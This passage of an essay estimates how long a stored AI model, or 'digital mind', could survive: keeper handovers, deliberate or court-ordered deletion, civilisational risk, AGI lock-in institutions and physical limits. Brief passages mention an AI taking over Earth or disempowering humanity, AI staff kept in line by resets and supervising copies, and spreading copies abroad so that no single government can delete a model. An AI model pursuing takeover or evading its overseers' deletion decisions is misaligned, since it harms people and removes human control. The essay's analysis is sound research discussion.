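With a handover probability of 80%, the chance of lasting 50 years rises from 3% to 50%, although no keeper lasts any longer. The 44% in the table is the share of closed research repositories that had moved their data elsewhere. This is only a rough guide, because a company's secret model may be harder to hand over than a public dataset. The new keeper would need legal rights to the model and enough security to prevent theft, and the old company's creditors might prefer to sell the model.

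A keeper can improve these odds while it is still healthy. It could name a successor, give that successor an encrypted copy, and put money aside for storage. It could also practise the handover, since a successor that has never run the model may discover too late that essential software is missing.

Ten years may be the wrong half-life for a leading AI company, which may be unusually valuable to investors and governments or unusually exposed to competition and lawsuits. With a half-life of 30 years and no handover, the 50-year figure would be 31% instead of 3%. Anyone using a single figure should therefore show how much it changes under other plausible half-lives.

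### When someone decides to delete it

A healthy keeper may also choose to delete a mind to save money, protect trade secrets or prevent others from using a model it considers dangerous. Extra copies do not protect against this if the same keeper controls all of them.

Courts and regulators can order deletion too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its customers' photos. In 2023 The New York Times asked a US court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporated its articles. A legal order could apply to every copy a company controls, and Anthropic's exception for legal requirements would let it comply.

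Giving copies to keepers in different countries protects the mind if one company or government decides to delete it. Publishing the weights offers stronger protection, because nobody can recall every download. xAI did this with Grok 2.5, one of its older models, in August 2025. But publication also lets strangers alter the mind, run it however they like or use it to cause harm. A keeper who cares about the mind's welfare might reasonably accept a higher risk of losing it rather than publish the weights.

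The risk of deliberate deletion is difficult to measure, but a keeper can state its assumptions. Suppose the leadership changes every seven years, and each new leadership has a 5% chance of deciding to delete the mind. After 49 years and seven changes, the chance that nobody has deleted it is about 70%. If the archive's rules required two bodies to approve any deletion, the chance might be much higher, but only if those bodies were really independent of each other.

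Adding the annual rates of the risks in this section gives their combined rate. The five-site archive, in which one loss in 1,000 hits every copy, has an annual risk of about 0.04% from technical faults. A keeper half-life of ten years with an 80% chance of a successful handover adds about 1.4%, and a 5% chance of deliberate deletion every seven years adds about 0.7%. At these rates, the record has a 34% chance of lasting 50 years and a 12% chance of lasting a century.

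Eliminating every technical fault would raise the probability of surviving 50 years by less than one percentage point. Raising the chance of a successful handover from 80% to 90% would increase that survival probability to 48%. These inputs are illustrative, but the technical risk would have to be many times higher before better storage became the priority. For a keeper who already has several well-maintained copies, finding a reliable successor is probably the best way to improve the mind's chances.

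## Whether civilisation's risks will fall and stay low

Every keeper depends on a society that supplies electricity, makes computer chips and has some reason to maintain an archive. If civilisation collapsed, all the keepers would fail together, leaving nobody to take over. With careful handovers, a digital mind can survive the failure of many companies, but it can last for millions of years only if the risk to civilisation falls to a very low level and stays there.

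The "time of perils" hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the view that civilisation's risks will fall and stay low. On this view, humanity has acquired technologies that could destroy it before learning to control them, so the next few centuries are unusually dangerous, but a civilisation that survives them will be safe for a very long time. People who hold this view tend to think the present danger is high. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad that challenges the hypothesis, quotes Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential) by 2100. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 19%.

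### How short and how safe

The usual model began with Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended it. In its simplest form, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If each century counts as 1, this is the expected number of further centuries that civilisation survives. It is 4 when r is 20% and 999 when r is 0.1%.

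Thorstad asked how valuable it is to reduce the risk to civilisation. If every century carries the same risk r and each century survived has value v, then surviving this century is worth v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by fr, so the benefit is fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher r makes the rise in the chance of survival larger but the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel. Anyone who thinks both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value therefore needs a further assumption. Thorstad argues that the best one available is the time of perils, the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low.

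To add it, he supposes that civilisation faces a risk of r per century for N centuries, then a much lower risk for ever. The chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. At 20% a century, civilisation has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50. The last three columns of the table below give the chance of reaching safety and then lasting another million years.

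| Perilous centuries | Chance of reaching safety | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century | Later risk 1 in a million a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.003% | 24% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 12% | 32% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0005% | 4% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.00005% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 6 in 10 billion | 5 in a million | 1 in 71,000 |

The perilous period therefore has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad reaches the same two conditions by calculating the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. (His text gives this figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16 for that case.) If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

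Even if the risk fell to 1% a century, or about one in 10,000 a year, and stayed there, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 10^−43. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years requires a risk of less than about two in a million a century. A 50% chance requires a risk of about seven in 100 million a century.

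Uncertainty about the floor on annual risk raises the estimated chance of long-term survival, as uncertainty about an archive's rate of loss does. Someone who is 90% sure that the floor is one in 10,000 a year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 10 million, should put the chance of lasting a million years at 9%.

### Why the risk might fall

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Time of perils* lists his reasons. Wealth and technology should protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilisation should stop engineered diseases, and local production should let supply chains regrow after a disruption. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI systems that reliably do what people intend could block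 dangerous ones, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

A 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner puts the argument from wealth in mathematical form. In the model, society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. Risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where ε and β are constants, so it rises with consumption C and falls with safety output H. As people grow richer, another purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its workers optimally moves more of them into safety. Under some conditions the risk then falls fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

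Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that it applies to the dangers that worry people most. Engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology more than from consumption, and safety research can also create danger. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Societies also do not spend optimally on safety, because it benefits everyone and each country would rather let others pay for it.

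He objects that space settlement would give little protection for millennia. Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at about one in 10,000, against one in six for all risks, so protection from asteroids and volcanoes removes very little of the total. A colony on Mars would not stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat, but civilisation must survive for millennia before it has such settlements.

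Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would produce such a large fall in risk. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to care about. He thinks the pessimist needs a much larger change.

Thorstad tests the causes mostly one at a time, but their effects could multiply. To go from 20% to 0.01% a century, the risk must fall by a factor of 2,000. Better cooperation might cut it by a factor of 20, and defensive technology and greater wealth by a factor of 10 each, which together would be enough. He accepts that a combination of virtues might succeed, but he has seen no detailed argument that it would. Nobody has measured how much any of these changes would reduce the risk, and some could increase it.

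Readers of the online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* challenged the assumption that the later risk stays constant. One pointed out that engineers routinely make machines thousands of times less likely to fail, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane. Thorstad replied that in most models, a chance of surviving for ever requires the risk to fall at least exponentially. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the hazard of 0.01/n² given earlier falls far more slowly than an exponential and still leaves a chance of surviving for ever.

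Another reader argued that the hypothesis should not seem surprising, because the risk was low for most of human history and a rise followed by a fall is no stranger than a permanent rise. A third reader replied that the risk might also oscillate or wander at random. Evidence from past centuries can't settle this, because the main dangers come from technologies that did not exist then.

### When the danger returns

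A few thousand safe years would not prove that the danger was over. Suppose a dangerous new technology arrives every 10,000 years and brings one century with a 20% risk, and civilisation faces no risk in between. The average risk is only 0.2% a century, but a million years contains 100 of these crises, and the chance of surviving them all is about two in 10 billion.

The chance of survival improves greatly if crises become rarer. If they come after 10,000 years, 100,000 years, a million years and so on, only six occur in a billion years, and the chance of surviving them is 26%. That chance still falls towards zero over longer periods, because each crisis is as dangerous as the last. If each crisis is also half as dangerous as the one before, the chance of surviving for ever is 65%.

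Crises may become rarer, because part of the danger comes from introducing a technology for the first time. That part depends on how many dangerous technologies are left to discover rather than on how many centuries pass. If five remain and each has a 20% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving them all is 33%, whether they arrive over 200 years or 200,000. Once people have learned to live with the last one, that source of risk disappears. But no one knows how many remain, and some technologies stay dangerous long after their discovery.

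### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils as too large for his paper. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed case for part of it in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

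The first step is to preserve the goals. A written constitution can't cover every new question, but a stored mind that understands the constitution's purpose can answer questions the text doesn't cover. Error correction and copies kept in distant places can protect that mind from damage.

The institution then has to act on the goals. Human institutions rely on staff who have their own aims, grow old and hand over to successors with different views. Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers joined a coup or failed to stop it. AI staff that shared the institution's goals would remove these weaknesses. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system goals, but Finnveden and colleagues think this institution would need a solution only to an easier version of the problem. Its AI staff need not be more intelligent than humans, and if it has no serious rivals, it can check them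 using methods that take a lot of time and resources.

Finally, the institution must keep outsiders from destroying it. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself, it could watch for rivals and stop them before they became dangerous. The natural disasters most likely to threaten the whole world would do so mainly by filling the sky with dust for a few years. An AI civilisation could survive this by using energy sources that do not depend on sunlight.

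The weakest step is keeping the goals fixed while the AI systems learn. An AI system may store its values in the same habits and concepts it uses to understand the world, as humans seem to, so new experience could change those values. Error correction would not prevent this, because the change would happen while the computer was working correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, tell them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. It could also use less-informed copies to supervise those that have learned more. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress, but if it halted progress too early, it might not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

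A majority vote removes random drift, but not an error that all the copies and their supervisors share. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

They make exceptions for three threats that no institution on Earth could control. An alien civilisation might already be stronger at first contact, usable energy will eventually run out, and some unforeseen physical event might disrupt the universe. They consider aliens the most likely of these to upset a stable society. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and the 20% mentioned earlier is their more cautious minimum. They are more confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, which would be compatible with complete stagnation.

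These estimates cover only whether such an institution is feasible. The probability that a civilisation will build one is lower, because people must also agree to do it and finish before a catastrophe stops them.

### Which ending comes first

*AGI and Lock-in* gives one general reason to expect stability in the end. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will enter one eventually, provided it survives long enough. This makes the outcome a race. Suppose that each year there is a chance s of reaching a safe, stable state and a chance r of ruin, and that otherwise nothing changes. The race is still undecided after k years with probability (1 − s − r)^k, so the chance that safety comes first is

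s + (1 − s − r)s + (1 − s − r)²s + … = s/(s + r)

The chance that safety arrives before ruin depends only on the ratio of their rates. If safety has a 10% chance of arriving each century and ruin a 20% chance, safety comes first one time in three. Halving both rates delays the result without changing the odds, so a delay helps only if it reduces the danger proportionally more than it reduces progress towards safety.

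The chance of survival is much higher if safety could arrive in any century than if the perilous period has a fixed length. Suppose that the risk of ruin is 20% a century and that safety has a 2% chance of arriving in each century, so it would take 50 centuries on average if ruin didn't come first. The chance that safety comes first is 2/22, or 9%, compared with 1 in 70,000 if the period lasts exactly 50 centuries. Almost all of the 9% comes from cases where safety arrives early. Someone who is unsure how long the peril will last would therefore underestimate the chance of survival by putting their average guess for N into Thorstad's formula.

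The rates at which civilisation reaches a stable state or is destroyed may change over time and may be linked. Advanced AI could raise both by making lasting institutions feasible and by creating new ways to destroy civilisation. The formula also assumes that a stable state never fails. If it has even a small constant chance of failing, reaching it only delays civilisation's destruction.

Stability could also arrive gradually. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a government that secures its power for ten years, then uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's chance of lasting for ever depends on how its risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10% in every stage, the government has about a 17% chance of lasting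 a million years and no chance of lasting for ever. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the chance of lasting for ever is 81%.

"Ruin" also needs a careful definition, because human extinction would not necessarily leave a digital mind with nobody to maintain it. MacAskill thinks that an AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, which might keep old digital minds or erase them. He also thinks that if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a technological civilisation eventually. That could take many millions of years, and the most durable storage media are claimed to last only 10,000, so an unattended archive would be very unlikely to survive until then.

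### Whether a stable society would keep the mind

A society that lasts for a million years may still delete a particular mind in its first decade, perhaps because it sees the mind as a threat. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* stays secure partly by stopping anyone from running AI systems that could challenge it, and an old mind with values of its own might fall under that ban. The institution could also keep a record of the mind but never allow anyone to run it.

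The safest minds in such a society would be those it used to interpret its founding goals. It would have good reason to keep many exact copies of them, but it might wake each copy for one judgement and then reset it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems could matter morally too. They add that it may be possible to design minds that such treatment does not harm. The treatment could still harm a mind that was not designed for it.

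A society might also alter the mind. MacAskill expects people to be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and digital people to be able to edit their own. A dictator could then rule with little surveillance, because the population would be minds designed to approve. If someone rewrote an archived mind this way, the altered version would continue, but it might not count as a survivor under the definition the keeper chose. The change could also be hard to reverse, because a mind edited to want its new preferences would not ask for its old ones back. The mind's best protection is therefore an unedited copy that someone else controls.

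Cost is less likely to destroy the record of a digital mind than to stop the mind from running. Storing a model's weights already costs little, and a society with advanced AI could be extremely rich. But running a mind uses computing power that others will want for as long as the society exists, so the society might store the mind forever and never pay to run it.

Early decisions about these questions could last. The post *Here Are The Pathways* uses "lock-in" to mean a feature of the world, typically a harmful one, that becomes stable for centuries or longer. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI starts to improve explosively within ten years, and expects several means of lasting control to follow in quick succession. He worries that people will then lock in the moral views of their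 time by designing successors who share them. Norms for digital minds are especially unready to be locked in, because promises like Anthropic's are only company policies.

For a digital mind, a permanent decision can be much better or much worse than one that people keep reviewing. If leadership changes every seven years and each new leadership has a 5% chance of deleting the mind, as assumed earlier, the chance that nobody has deleted it after 1,000 years is 0.07%. If a society instead decides once and never reconsiders, with a 30% chance of choosing to keep the mind, the mind's chance stays at 30% for as long as the society lasts. That is better than repeated review at any date beyond about 164 years. But in the other 70% of cases nobody can correct the mistake, even if the society only banned the mind from running and the file is still intact.

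A society could lock in less than this. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection. A permanent rule might forbid destroying the record of a mind but let later generations decide how that mind should live. The rule would need an exception for a mind that wanted to end, or it could preserve someone against their will.

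Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of ruin, a 0.06% chance of reaching a stable society that keeps the mind and a 0.04% chance of reaching one that does not. If nothing else could destroy the mind, its chance of reaching a stable society that keeps it would be 0.06/0.2, or 30%. But it would take 500 years on average for one of these outcomes to occur, and until then the mind depends on ordinary keepers. Adding the 2.1% annual risk from hardware, failed handovers and deliberate deletion in the earlier example lowers the probability to 0.06/2.3, or 2.6%. Reducing that 2.1% to 0.1% would raise it to 20%, with no change in the prospects of civilisation.

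## How long known physics lets a mind run

A digital mind that a stable society never abandons still needs energy to think and matter to hold its record, and physics limits both. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out what the laws of physics allow, assuming that they never change and that physicists already know the ones that matter in the far future. Either assumption could be false, but making both lets us work out what today's theories imply for any mind.

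### The least energy a thought can use

Every computer gives off heat. Better engineering could in principle remove most of it, but not the part that comes from erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before. Thermodynamics does not let that uncertainty vanish, so it has to move into the surroundings as an amount of entropy equal to k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding this much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an energy of at least

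E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is proportional to temperature, so thinking can use less energy in colder surroundings. One joule can power at most 3 × 10^20 erasures at room temperature, and a hundred times as many at 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K), roughly the present temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. That radiation cools as the universe expands, so a joule could power far more erasures in the distant future.

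A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running its steps backwards to clear its memory. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even this kind of machine must erase bits to get new blank memory and to correct errors. A mind with finite memory therefore can't keep learning, or keep correcting errors in its memory, without using energy.

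### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thinking. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not the matter it is made from. He also assumed that an exact copy of a creature, built to run at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

On these assumptions, a mind's rate of thinking is proportional to its temperature T, while the power it uses is proportional to T². Halving the temperature halves both the number of thoughts per year and the energy each thought needs. Suppose the mind lets its temperature fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Its total thinking, which Dyson called subjective time, then grows without limit as the logarithm of t. Its power use falls as 1/t², so the total energy it uses over all time is finite.

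The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. Dyson showed that as the temperature T drops, the most power a body can radiate falls as T³, faster than the power the mind uses, so below a certain temperature the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, he put this minimum at about 10^−21 K. A mind that can't cool any further uses energy at a constant rate, so a finite store runs out.

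Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiator continues to shed heat. If the share of time it spends awake is proportional to its temperature T, its average rate of thinking is proportional to T² and its average power to T³. If T falls with time t as t^(−p), total thinking is infinite when p is at most 1/2, and total energy is finite when p is above 1/3, so any value between these satisfies both conditions. The table uses p = 0.4 and gives time in multiples of the starting age. Its units of thinking and energy are the amounts a fully awake mind would do and use in one starting age at its original temperature.

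| Time | Share of time awake | Total thinking | Total energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1% | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10^10 | 0.01% | 495 | 4.95 |
| 10^20 | 0.000001% | 50,000 | 4.9995 |
| No limit | Tends to 0 | Infinite | 5 |

The mind never uses more than five units of energy, and there is no limit to how much it thinks. But the thinking becomes so sparse that, late in the scheme, the mind's age has to grow 32-fold for its total thinking to double.

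### Alarm clocks and lost memories

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman argued that the scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. They accepted that the energy supply is finite, because matter and radiation thin out faster than any civilisation could gather them, and then challenged the hibernation strategy.

A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock. An ordinary clock uses energy and can't run below a certain temperature, so it eventually exhausts the mind's energy store. Any clock can also break, and a sleeping mind can't repair it. With finite matter, the mind can build only a finite number of spare clocks, which, like a fixed number of backup copies, protect it for a long time but not forever.

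Krauss and Starkman's more general objection is that a mind cannot keep erasing information forever. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the mind in a state of lower energy. Infinitely many erasures would require an infinite series of lower and lower energy states, which no finite system has. A mind could avoid erasing by shuffling the same data forever, but Krauss and Starkman would not call that life.

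According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument still works if the mind is analogue instead of digital. This does little to help the minds considered here, which are software. Error correction also depends on digital storage, so an analogue mind might avoid Krauss and Starkman's objection but accumulate small errors until nothing of the original remained.

### What a cosmological constant changes

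Dyson wrote before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the unknown cause dark energy. In the standard theory it is a cosmological constant, meaning that empty space has a positive energy density that stays the same as the universe expands.

A constant of this kind gives every observer a horizon, and nothing sent out now can ever get beyond it. Krauss and Starkman put it at about 18 billion light years away. Galaxies outside our local supercluster are moving towards it, and in a little over two trillion years their light will be too stretched for anyone here to detect. A mind that started up after that could learn about other superclusters only from old records, and it would have only the matter its ancestors had collected. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a region the size of a supercluster holds about 3 × 10^47 kg, more than four-fifths of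 it dark matter, which may be useless for building computers.

The horizon also gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.67 × 10^−30 K. In about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will have cooled to this temperature, and after that the surroundings get no colder. A machine can't use the horizon's radiation as fuel, because cooling the machine below that temperature would take more energy than it could gain.

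A minimum temperature makes Dyson's scheme fail, because each erasure then requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only finitely many erasures. The number could still be vast. Sandberg and colleagues describe a supercluster-sized civilisation that runs at 10^−8 K and uses about as much power as a large power plant produces. It could last 5.7 × 10^44 years and perform 10^93 erasures. Dyson estimated that a human uses up about 10^23 bits per second of awareness. At that rate, 10^93 erasures would support about 3 × 10^62 years of one person's experience.

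Storing the mind without running it only delays its loss. The atoms in any storage medium slowly shift, so an archive must sometimes correct errors, and each correction requires erasing information, which uses energy. Once the energy for repairs runs out, the record decays. Under a true cosmological constant, the probability of indefinite survival is therefore zero for a stored record as well as for a running mind.

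### Infinite time with finitely many thoughts

A finite memory would limit what a mind could think even if energy were unlimited and nothing ever broke. A memory of 10 bits has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. If each state determines the next, a machine with 1,024 states must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. Random choices would break up the cycle but would not add any new states.

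Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster could store at most about 10^69 bits in practice. A mind that used all of it would have 2^(10^69) possible states, a number with more than 10^68 digits. Because that number is finite, the mind would eventually run out of new thoughts.

Whether the repetition matters depends on what the keeper values. Someone who thinks a repeated joy is as good as a new one could count the repetitions as an infinite amount of good experience, while someone who cares about discovery or growth would count only the finite part before the repetition starts.

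### Whether to sleep until the universe is colder

If erasing a bit will one day take much less energy, a mind might do best to save its energy and wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest that it could explain why we see no alien civilisations. At the final temperature of the universe, each joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can at today's 3 K. Converting the mass of the Earth to energy and using it then would allow more computation than converting the whole observable universe to energy now.

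Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this assumes a civilisation can put its entropy only in the background radiation. The universe is full of matter that is not in equilibrium and can absorb more entropy. For example, a civilisation could run an engine between a hot body and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and move the resulting entropy into the cold body until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The limiting resource is negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy and the most it could have. Erasing one bit of memory uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature or date.

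Waiting does help once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. Its only remaining resource is then the difference between that matter and the colder background. If the matter is R times as hot as the background, the number of erasures available is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

This is 6.7 when R is 10 and 94 when R is 100, so waiting for the background to become ten times colder allows 14 times as many erasures. But Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation gets this gain only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every other difference in temperature.

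The rebuttal seems right, which means a mind can avoid the great risk of waiting. Even if the hazard during the wait were only one in a billion a year, the chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years would be about 10^−608. Bennett and colleagues do give a reason to think slowly, because each step of a realistic computer wastes less energy when it takes longer. But a mind can think slowly and still be awake to supervise its own repairs. Thinking slowly doesn't make the total amount of computation infinite, since the negentropy within reach is finite.

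### Processes that end thought and processes that destroy records

Some far-future events would cut off a mind's energy but leave its record intact, at least for a while, and others would destroy the record. The table uses Dyson's 1979 estimates of the times for stars cooling, galaxies breaking up, black holes evaporating and solids flowing. The times for star formation and proton decay come from Sandberg and colleagues.

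| Process | Years from now | Uncertainty | Effect on a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star formation dies out | 10^9 to 10^10 | Depends on how much gas galaxies keep | Ends the supply of new stars; records survive |
| The last small stars cool | 10^14 | Fairly small | Stops computation that runs on starlight; records survive |
| Galaxies break up | 10^19 | Rough estimate | Destroys records that fall into a central black hole; most stars escape |
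| Protons decay | At least 10^34, if ever | Nobody has observed it | Destroys all records and all hardware |
| Black holes evaporate | 10^64 for the Sun's mass, up to 10^100 for a galaxy's | Nobody has observed it | Removes a last large store of energy, so computation stops; records outside survive |
| Solid matter flows like a liquid | 10^65 | Rough estimate | Destroys any record that nobody rewrites |
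| The vacuum decays | Probably over 10^50, if ever | Tens of powers of ten | Destroys everything it reaches |

Proton decay is the earliest process in the table that would destroy every record. Physicists have searched for it without success, so they can give only a minimum lifetime for the proton. Bennett and colleagues cite a weaker limit of about 10^29 years. If protons live 10^34 years on average, a one-kilogram archive loses a particle about every 17 million years, which error correction could easily handle at first. After 10^35 years, only about one particle in 22,000 would remain. Making more copies would not help, because the matter they require would decay at the same rate.

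Vacuum decay could destroy a mind without warning. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a random quantum event could create a small bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy all the atoms in its path. Calculations based on the known particles usually give an expected wait of well over 10^50 years, but the result is extremely sensitive to the mass of the top quark, and undiscovered particles could change it completely.

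If vacuum decay has a constant rate, however small, the chance of a mind lasting forever is zero, as it is with any constant hazard. At a rate of 10^−100 a year, though, a mind would have a 99% chance of avoiding it for 10^98 years.

Sending copies far apart offers some protection. Once two copies are beyond each other's horizons, a bubble that destroys one can never reach the other, but the survivor can't replace the lost copy either. If a thousand isolated copies each face the same constant risk, the last survivor will probably last several times longer than a single copy would, but eventually all of them will disappear.

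### Whether dark energy is changing

The horizon limits depend on dark energy staying constant, which recent observations give some reason to doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures how fast the universe expanded at different times, using a characteristic distance between galaxies, now about 500 million light years, as a ruler. The DESI team released first-year results in 2024 and, in March 2025, results from three years of data covering nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars.

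Astronomers usually combine these data with measurements of the background radiation and of supernovae (exploding stars). *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists, in standard deviations (σ), how strongly each combination favours dark energy that changes over time. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries.

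| DESI data combined with | 2024 release | 2025 release | After supernova recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background radiation | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| The same, with PantheonPlus supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.3σ |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.3σ |

Recalibrating the supernovae brought the three catalogues into close agreement but weakened the strongest result from 4.2σ to 3.3σ. Chance would produce a 4.2σ result about once in 37,000 tries and a 3.3σ result about once in 1,000. Physicists normally claim a discovery only at 5σ, or about once in 1.7 million. The DESI data alone differ from a cosmological constant by only 2.3σ, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

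The need to combine data sets is also a weakness. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that if dark energy is constant, the DESI and background-radiation data disagree by 2σ to 3.7σ. Letting dark energy change reduces the disagreement, but an undetected error in one of the measurements might also explain it. The same review describes an analysis that found no evidence that dark energy changes.

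More data have not settled whether dark energy is changing. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either. Astronomers expect the analysis of DESI's full five years of data, covering about 47 million galaxies and quasars, in 2027. An extension of the survey runs until December 2028, according to the *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026). For now, changing dark energy is a serious possibility, but someone estimating a mind's lifespan should not treat it as established.

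### What fading or strengthening dark energy would mean

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. As space expands, dark energy thins out if w is above −1 and grows denser if w is below −1.

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2003), Freese and Kinney worked out how thinning dark energy would affect Dyson's scheme. If w stays fixed between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, but the horizon grows and its temperature falls as 1/t. The hibernating mind in the earlier table only needs its temperature to fall as t^(−0.4), so its surroundings stay colder than it is. It can therefore keep shedding heat and thinking forever on a finite store of energy.

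Freese and Kinney also argue that a growing horizon keeps making lower energy states available, which would answer Krauss and Starkman's objection about erasure. They call this argument speculative and doubt that a system with endless new states really counts as finite. They do not solve the broken alarm clock problem. As long as the expansion accelerates, new matter stays out of reach and memory stays finite. Freese and Kinney conclude that life might continue forever but that every individual is mortal, though a keeper who counts repeated thoughts as survival could disagree.

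The DESI results favour a w that is above −1 today and was lower in the past. The usual formula is

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value and w_a describes the change. If w₀ and w_a were both −0.8, for instance, w would reach −1/3 once the universe had grown by 58%, and dark energy would no longer drive any acceleration. But cosmologists chose the formula to fit the past, and there is little reason to trust it about the future.

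If dark energy faded completely, the expansion would continue but slow down, and the minimum temperature would disappear. This is close to the case Dyson studied. Krauss and Starkman are still pessimistic about such a universe, arguing that gravity would either leave life on isolated islands with finite energy or keep gathering matter into larger and larger structures that would end as black holes.

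Dark energy could also fall below zero. It would then pull space together and turn the expansion into a collapse, or Big Crunch, and the rising heat would destroy every record. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a collapse a remote possibility. The simple collapsing universe that Dyson considered ends in about 10^11 years, and he thought that burrowing underground would prolong survival by only a few million years.

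If dark energy strengthens instead, it eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms. The *Resource Letter* (2007), a guide to research on dark energy, lists work on this ending, known as the Big Rip. Freese and Kinney's equation for the expansion rate, applied to a constant w below −1, gives the approximate time left as

2/(3 × |1 + w| × H)

where 1/H is now about 14 billion years. That is about 100 billion years if w is −1.1 and about a trillion if it is −1.01. The closer w is to −1, the later the Big Rip comes, so measurements that agree with a cosmological constant can never entirely rule it out.

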